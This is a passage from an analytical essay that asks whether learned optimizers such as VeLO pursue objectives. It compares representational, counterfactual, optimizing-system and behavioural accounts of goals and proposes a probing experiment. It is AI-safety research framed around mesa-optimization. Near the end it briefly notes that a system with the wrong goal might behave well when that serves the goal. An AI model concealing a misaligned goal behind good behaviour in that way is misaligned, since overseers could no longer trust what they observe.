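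The researchers used two main methods. One was to hold an optimizer's internal state fixed, vary the gradient and plot the resulting update. The slope of that curve is the effective learning rate. The other was to look for fixed points, states that stay put as long as the gradient stays constant. Near a fixed point, even a complicated recurrent network behaves almost linearly, and its state separates into independent parts that each follow a simple formula:

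vⱼ ← βⱼvⱼ + αⱼg + constant

Apart from the constant, this is momentum, a standard technique that keeps a fading total of past gradients. Here g is the gradient, αⱼ is a learning rate and βⱼ sets how slowly the total fades. With β = 0.9, a gradient still has 35% of its original effect after ten steps.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Moving the state in a slowly fading direction shifts the whole update curve up or down | All four tasks, with several such directions for MNIST |
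| Gradient clipping | The update levels off as the gradient grows | Strong for Rosenbrock, slight for regression; for MNIST the curve bends back |
| Learning-rate schedule | With the gradient held at zero, the state still drifts, and the slope rises and then falls | Regression and MNIST |
| Learning-rate adaptation | With the gradient held at a large value, the state settles where the slope is shallower | Regression, Rosenbrock and two moons; the MNIST optimizer varied its rate by another mechanism |

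The evidence for momentum is especially good. One optimizer for the regression task performed about as well as momentum, and the researchers found a single direction in its state whose β and α matched the best settings for ordinary momentum. Running only the dynamics in that direction gave almost the same result as running the full optimizer. The MNIST optimizer used lower learning rates for biases than for other weights, but the researchers describe this as only a correlation, since the optimizer may have been responding to something else that differed between them.

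None of these mechanisms requires an encoded objective. Momentum needs a decaying sum of past gradients, and a schedule needs something that tracks time. The schedule is also a problem for the simplest version of the representation account, which says that an optimizer's objective is whatever quantity it encodes and uses. The optimizer's drifting state encodes roughly how many steps have passed, and this affects its updates, but the step count is not its goal. The account therefore has to require that the encoded quantity serve as a standard, meaning that the rule favours some updates over others because of how they would affect that quantity.

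These findings don't settle what is inside VeLO. In the optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, each copy received the gradient of a single weight and no information about the rest of the network, so it had little information for forecasting the loss. VeLO's LSTM, by contrast, receives loss readings and shares information between tensors. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also didn't test whether their optimizers encoded a loss or a forecast, and they say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms fit together.

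### Moves that don't lower the loss immediately

Evidence that an optimizer prepares for later steps would make an encoded forecast more plausible. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) found a possible example of such preparation by studying updates instead of internal states. Many networks have symmetries, which are ways to change the weights without changing the output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and its loss is ½(uv − 2)². Doubling u and halving v leaves the loss the same, and the gradient never points along a path of such changes.

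Such a move can still help later. At u = v = 1, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient has length 1.41. At u = 2 and v = 0.5, the loss is still 0.5 but the gradient has length 2.06. A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the square of that length, so a step from the second point would lower it more than twice as much.

Sobotka and colleagues found that their learned optimizers moved along symmetries far more than SGD or Adam did, especially at the start of a run, when the loss was falling fastest. Penalizing these movements during meta-training produced much slower optimizers. The researchers suggest that the optimizers may have been searching for better starting points for the next step.

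An optimizer can move along symmetries without forecasting anything, though. Lion, a simple formula that researchers discovered through an automated search over programs, does so using only the sign of an average of gradients. The penalty may also have slowed the learned optimizers simply by restricting their updates.

Little work from 2024 to 2026 seems to have examined the internal mechanisms of learned optimizers. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still describes their internal states as opaque. Metz and colleagues studied VeLO mostly from the outside, through its losses and step sizes, and said it was difficult to understand what the optimizer was doing.

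### A probing experiment for VeLO

A researcher could look for an encoded objective directly. The first stage would be to run the frozen VeLO on several hundred tasks, save the LSTM's state h partway through each run, and let the run finish. The researcher would then fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the state:

forecast = a · h + b

The probe should predict what fraction of the current loss will remain at the end, not the final loss. VeLO's loss readings don't depend on the size of the loss, so its state may contain little information about the actual value. The probe also has to work on tasks the researcher did not use to fit it.

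A successful probe would not be enough, because VeLO's inputs might already predict the outcome. If a run is 90% complete and the loss has been level for a long time, little will probably change, and a probe could predict this from the LSTM's state even if the state only retained its inputs. The researcher should therefore fit a second probe to the recent inputs alone, and a third to the state of an LSTM with random weights. The forecast would be interesting only if the first probe clearly predicted the outcome better than both.

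The second stage would test whether VeLO uses the forecast. The researcher would leave the inputs unchanged and edit the state:

h → h + δa/‖a‖

Moving the LSTM's hidden state a distance δ along the probe's weight vector a raises the decoded forecast by δ‖a‖. If the updates change no more than they do after random edits of the same size, the forecast probably doesn't affect them. For example, if one unit predicted the final loss perfectly but no later computation used it, the probe would succeed but editing that unit wouldn't change the updates.

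The three candidates would need different evidence.

If VeLO pursues low final task loss, then editing its forecast of that loss to be worse should make it do what would help in a run that really was going badly, and its response should depend on how many steps remain. Even this response could be a reflex that meta-training had tied to bad forecasts. Much stronger evidence would be that VeLO makes separate forecasts for two possible updates and chooses the better one, and that swapping the forecasts reverses its choice. That would also show that VeLO searches.

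To show that VeLO's target is present progress, a researcher would need to find an internal estimate of progress that affected the updates when edited on its own. Decoding whether the loss is falling would prove almost nothing, because VeLO receives readings of the loss. The internal estimate would also have to lead VeLO to favour updates that improved it even when they made the final loss worse. The long stretch before VeLO's late fall in loss would be a good place to look, since faster progress at that stage can conflict with a better final result.

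An ordinary probe can't find the average over tasks, because a probe can only detect something that varies, and the average doesn't change during a run or from one task to the next. The researcher would have to compare several rules meta-trained on different mixtures of tasks. Even then, information about the mixture could be present without being a target. In the earlier one-weight example, meta-training chose θ = 5/14, or 0.357, for an equal mixture of flat and steep tasks. If a quarter of the tasks were steep, it would choose 0.4, and if three-quarters were, about 0.341. Someone who knew the setup could work out the mixture from θ, yet the rule would only be multiplying gradients by a number. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that information about a base objective could end up in a system's expectations about its tasks and not in its own objective.

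Nobody appears to have published this experiment. It would require modest resources, since Metz and colleagues released VeLO's weights, along with those of other optimizers meta-trained in different settings. A positive result in the second stage would be strong evidence for one of the candidates, but a negative result would be weaker evidence because a simple probe can miss information that a network encodes in a more complex form.

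### Targets without representations

Failing to find a represented target would also matter less if a controller can have a target without representing it. Demski points out that real thermostats represent their target temperature, but that one could build a similar device with its sensors and corrections so entangled that no single part represented it. Plants, a more complicated case, achieve a great deal in difficult surroundings with no apparent representation of a goal.

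A system can also represent its objective without searching. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers by search, so the missile would not count as one, although it represents its objective and steers by it. They assume that search makes a system's objective coherent enough to study, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. VeLO would be like the missile if it steered by a single forecast of the final loss without comparing updates. It would then be odd to deny that the final loss was its target merely because it didn't search.

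A system that represents nothing is a harder problem for the representation account. Its defenders can reply that only an encoded objective gives a definite answer. Demski accepts that a controller's objective may have to be inferred from outside, or chosen by the person analysing it, with no uniquely correct choice. Inferring objectives from behaviour is also difficult, because the behaviour of almost anything, including a bottle cap, fits some objective.

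But two thermostats can both switch the heating on below 20 degrees by different means. One stores the number 20 and compares it with a reading. The other has a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit at 20 degrees. If only a stored number counts as a representation, the first thermostat has a target and the second has none, although they keep the room equally warm. If the shape of the strip counts as representing 20 degrees, the minus sign in SGD seems to count as representing a lower loss, which would mean the one-number rules have a target after all.

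## Counterfactual response as what fixes the target

On the counterfactual account, whether a system has a target, and what that target is, depends on how the system would behave if its actions had different effects. The thermostat that stores the number 20 and the one with the bending strip would respond alike to any change in the room, so they should count as having the same target or as both having none. Kenton and colleagues illustrate their version of this idea with a firm and a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would adapt its policy, choosing another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

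### The mouse and the cheese

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

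Going left gives the mouse a chance of 0.30. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. It would also go left if q stayed at 0.9 and the ice became so slippery that p fell to 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues divide the quantities in this example into two kinds. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single episode: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables, which include p, q and the mouse's decision rule, govern how those things happen. Suppose the mouse plays many episodes and can learn only from earlier ones. Changing q in every episode changes a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt to it. Moving the mouse by hand in one episode, after it has finished learning, changes only an object-level variable and doesn't affect its decision rule.

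The method can also separate what an agent wants from what it uses as a means. The mouse adapts to the ice, which affects its position, so it might seem to care about its position. To test this, an experimenter could hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Thermostats and trained policies usually fail the test on their own. If engineers altered a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, although the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known. Most policies from reinforcement learning would change only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent.

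### Three changes to a learned optimizer

An experimenter could change the task loss in one deployed run, change the meta-loss without retraining the rule, or change the meta-loss and retrain.

| Change | Frozen rule | Rule together with meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| Different task loss in one run | New gradients lead to new updates, with θ unchanged | The same, because a deployed run doesn't affect θ |
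| Different meta-loss, no retraining | No response | No response, because meta-training hasn't run again |
| Different meta-loss, with retraining | The old copy makes the same updates as before | Meta-training produces a new θ that suits the new score |

Changing the meta-loss without retraining is an unfair test of the larger system, because meta-training never runs on the new loss. Metz and colleagues did something close to the test with retraining when they meta-trained one architecture on training loss and again on validation loss, and got rules that treated the same kind of task differently.

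The result of changing the task loss is harder to interpret. The frozen rule behaves differently, but that may be a fixed reaction to new inputs rather than a change of policy. A mouse that always walks towards the smell of cheese goes left when the smell comes from the left and right when it comes from the right, but its policy is the same. Similarly, the one-number rule takes a step of 0.36 when the gradient is 1 and a step of 1.07 when the gradient is 3, but in both cases it multiplies the gradient by 5/14.

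This leaves two versions of the counterfactual account. If a change in behaviour is enough to fix the target, a frozen rule has the same target as SGD, which is whatever task loss the user supplies. If the policy itself has to change, a frozen rule has no target, and only the rule together with meta-training can have one.

Changing what the updates do tests the policy more directly. Suppose the training code adds each update to the weights instead of subtracting it, like the heater that cools. The frozen one-number rule would then increase every loss. Meta-training with the altered code would choose θ = −5/14, which would produce the same trained networks as before. If the code instead subtracted only half of each update, meta-training would choose 5/7.

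VeLO is more complicated because it has a memory. If the code tripled every update, the loss might rise early in the run, and VeLO would probably shorten its steps. Whether this is a change of policy depends on what counts as an episode. If an episode is a whole run, VeLO's policy is the fixed way θ makes it respond to the history of that run. If an episode is a single step, the policy is the tiny network that VeLO blends for that step, and the LSTM changes it in response to the results of earlier steps. In an online discussion with Kenton and colleagues, a reader raised a similar problem about people, who can change their policy after a single event. A model that holds every policy fixed within an episode leaves this out.

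Kenton and colleagues also require a response to disappear when the actions have no effect. Meta-training meets this condition. If the code discarded every update, the altered rules θ + ε and θ − ε would produce identical final losses. The difference between their scores would be zero, so meta-training would not move θ, whatever the meta-loss was. By contrast, the frozen VeLO would still shorten its steps when the readings rose, even after a thousand runs in which its updates did nothing, because it retains nothing from one run to the next.

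The cheese test also applies to the loss readings. If the developers replaced VeLO's readings with random numbers throughout meta-training, meta-training would still adapt θ to changes in how updates affect the final loss, but it would stop doing so if they randomized the scores instead. So for the rule together with meta-training, the readings are a means and the final loss is part of the goal.

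### Where the system ends

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) starts from a larger system than the frozen rule. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. An example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the program's current estimate with any number while it is running, it will still converge to the square root of two.

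A training run is often a system of this kind. It contains the network being trained, the data, the loss function and the update rule. Its target states are networks with a low task loss. If someone disturbs the network's weights partway through, later gradients reflect the damage and later updates can repair it.

With VeLO, the repair has to happen before the declared end of the run. Suppose a network with one weight, φ, and a loss of ½φ² is trained by a rule that uses a learning rate of 0.1 for 90 steps and 0.001 for the last ten. If the weight is reset to 1 after step 50, it falls to 0.015 by the end, but if it is reset after step 90, it only falls to 0.99. Flint suggests that one could define an optimizing system as one that tends towards its targets up to some time T. This definition suits VeLO, whose loss tends to drift upwards when a run continues past its declared end.

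Flint also discusses a tree, which grows towards its full size even if someone cuts off a branch. Natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of this particular tree. Similarly, meta-training explains θ but is no longer operating during a deployed run, so the run's target states are those with a low task loss.

It is less clear whether the rule is the part that does the optimizing. Many optimizing systems have no separate part that does this. Someone working to make money needs a liver, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. A training run is easier to divide this way than a person is. It resembles Flint's example of a robot moving a vase, which can recover if someone moves the vase but not if someone damages the robot's code. A run can recover from changes to φ, but reversing the sign of the rule's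 output would make it climb instead of descend.

Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target while leaving it just as robust. In a training run, people usually make such a change in the loss function, which is outside the rule. The target therefore depends on what we count as part of the system.

| System | What can change | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen rule alone | Its memory within a run | None, if a target requires a change of policy |
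| One training run | Also the trained network | Low task loss by the declared end |
| Training runs with meta-training | Also θ | Low final losses across many tasks |
| All of these with the developers | Also the tasks, the run lengths and the meta-loss | An optimizer that works reliably for its users |

Two people can therefore disagree about whether VeLO pursues the task loss or the meta-loss because they have different systems in mind. "VeLO" ordinarily means the software with its weights fixed, which is the top row. The answer is the task loss only if the system also includes the loss function and the network, neither of which is part of VeLO.

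The choice of variables matters even after the boundary is settled. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out what an agent ultimately cares about, their method treats the variables that lead to it as the agent's ultimate goals. A diagram of meta-training that includes the final loss on each task but omits the average would therefore make every final loss a separate goal. Adding the average would fix this for a rule with an exact meta-loss, but VeLO has no exact average to add because its developers scaled the gradients.

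### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is one way to ascribe goals to the frozen rule itself. Taking this stance means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This is justified when it helps predict what the system will do, even if the system never changes its policy.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a comparison between two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's outputs for its inputs, while an agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will mostly act to achieve it. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two kinds of description assign to the observed behaviour, and both kinds were equally likely beforehand, then:

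P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Each M is a weighted average over many descriptions, and shorter ones can have more weight. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description that includes a huge list of weights.

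SGD is like the thermostat, because "subtract the gradient times 0.01" is about as short as "lower the loss" and predicts its updates exactly. VeLO is more like AlphaGo's network, because a mechanical description has to include all of θ, whereas "it wants a low loss by the declared end" is short and often predicts the result of a run. But that short description predicts individual updates poorly, such as how large VeLO's update will be at step 3,000. This matters because Orseau and colleagues score a description by how well it predicts each action. Kenton and colleagues object that an approach based only on what a system actually does could count the pipe-blocking rock as an agent.

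MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a continuous measure. It compares how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does. For a single choice among n options, the formula is:

goal-directedness = max over β of E[log π_β(choice) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β is the probability of the choice if the system pursues the goal with competence β, where β = 0 means choosing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

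They prove that a system scores zero for any goal its actions can't affect. A frozen rule can't affect the meta-loss during a deployed run, so it would score zero for pursuing the meta-loss. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out a weakness in such results. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so zero is also the highest possible score. For the same reason, VeLO's zero shows only that its updates provide no evidence that it pursues the meta-loss.

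By another theorem, if a system's actions affect one variable only through a second, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first, provided the comparison allows any goal defined on either. VeLO's updates affect its loss readings only by changing the losses from which the code computes them. So in normal use, VeLO can't score higher on goal-directedness towards the readings than towards the sequence of losses.

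This doesn't single out the final loss as the target, because the updates affect the final loss only by changing the final weights, so VeLO must score at least as high for the weights as for the loss. In the extreme case, every deterministic rule gets the maximum score for its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the measure depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes.

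Their experiments also show that a goal narrower than the reward can predict behaviour better than the reward itself. In a small grid world, they calculated the best policy for reaching any square in a goal region. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but its score for the best-fitting goal they could find was still 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its movements better.

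### Several objectives for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In their glossary, Hubinger and colleagues define a system's "behavioral objective" as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. But even a complete record of a policy usually fits several objectives. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that two reward functions can have the same optimal policy, in which case watching that policy can't show which one the agent has.

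For example, two rules might both start with a learning rate of 0.2 and later cut it to 0.02. The fraction rule makes the cut nine-tenths of the way through the declared run, and the fixed rule makes it at step 900 whatever run length the user declares. If meta-training uses only 1,000-step runs, the two rules make identical updates on every task. The table gives their final losses on the two-direction bowl from the section on truncated runs.

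| Declared length | Fraction rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.005 | 0.014 |

Runs of 1,000 steps can't show whether a rule's target is a low loss at the declared end or a low loss at step 1,000, but a single 2,000-step run can. At step 1,000 of that run, the fixed rule has a loss of 0.019 and the fraction rule has a loss of 0.065, but by the end the fraction rule has the lower loss. VeLO resembles the fraction rule because the late fall in its loss shifts when the declared end changes.

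Even with the longer run, we can't tell what the fixed rule is pursuing. It may be competently pursuing a low loss at step 1,000, or pursuing a low final loss and doing it badly. Inferring a goal from behaviour always requires some assumption about competence. Without one, a rule that lowers the loss could even be a failed attempt to raise it. As Skalse and Abate report, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning both an agent's goal and its way of pursuing that goal from the same behaviour always allows some degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple answers.

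Skalse and Abate, citing Cao and colleagues, note that observing a system in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. For a learned optimizer, this would mean varying the declared length, the loss function and the readings separately. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes another common response, which is to add assumptions until only one reward function fits. The answer then depends on those assumptions as well as the behaviour.

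Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because there is no general way to choose between a goal and a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. For VeLO, the two goals might be a low final loss and a low final loss in runs of up to 200,000 steps. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be distinguished from other systems even in principle.

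*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests in altered environments with probes of the agents' internal activations, because a system with the wrong goal might still behave well when doing so serves that goal. A similar study of VeLO could combine runs of different declared lengths with the probing experiment in the previous section. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale whose lowest level is purely reactive behaviour with no represented goal, and a higher level requires a system to keep its goal through moderate disturbances. VeLO would be hard to place on this scale because its training runs may well recover from moderate disturbances, but nobody has found a represented goal inside it.

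### Goals inherited from makers

MacDermott and colleagues object that what counts as a mechanism is arbitrary. A modeller can draw the mouse example with or without separate mechanism variables, and the method of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only in the version that has them. For VeLO, the method finds an agent only if the modeller draws θ as a variable that depends on the meta-loss, rather than as a constant. One of the Kenton group replied in the online discussion that, in a repeated game, what varies within each round determines which variables are mechanisms. This works well for VeLO, since θ stayed fixed during each complete run of meta-training. It works less well for Celo2, because persistent evolution strategies can change θ partway through a run.

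A more serious worry is that including the creation process credits a system with its makers' goals. In the same discussion, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author replied that people would have a different reflex if they had evolved in a different kind of world. On this view, the reflex gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The author contrasted such systems with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant that fights for its queen probably doesn't quite qualify.

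Making this reply means accepting much of the objection. If VeLO inherits its agency, the system that adapts is meta-training, which inherits its score from the developers. There is no obvious place to stop tracing the inheritance, and each step outward changes the target. Appealing to inheritance also brings back the problem that identical one-number rules can get different answers because their histories differ.

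The idea of a proper agent suggests testing the frozen VeLO more strictly, by altering the effects of its updates during a run and seeing whether it compensates. If the code tripled its steps and VeLO responded by shortening them, that would be weak evidence. Even Adam would do this to some extent, because gradients that keep changing sign partly cancel in its running average. It would be much stronger evidence if VeLO reversed its steps when the code reversed their effect. Its mixing coefficients could produce such a reversal in principle, but meta-training never rewarded one, so it would be surprising if VeLO managed it.
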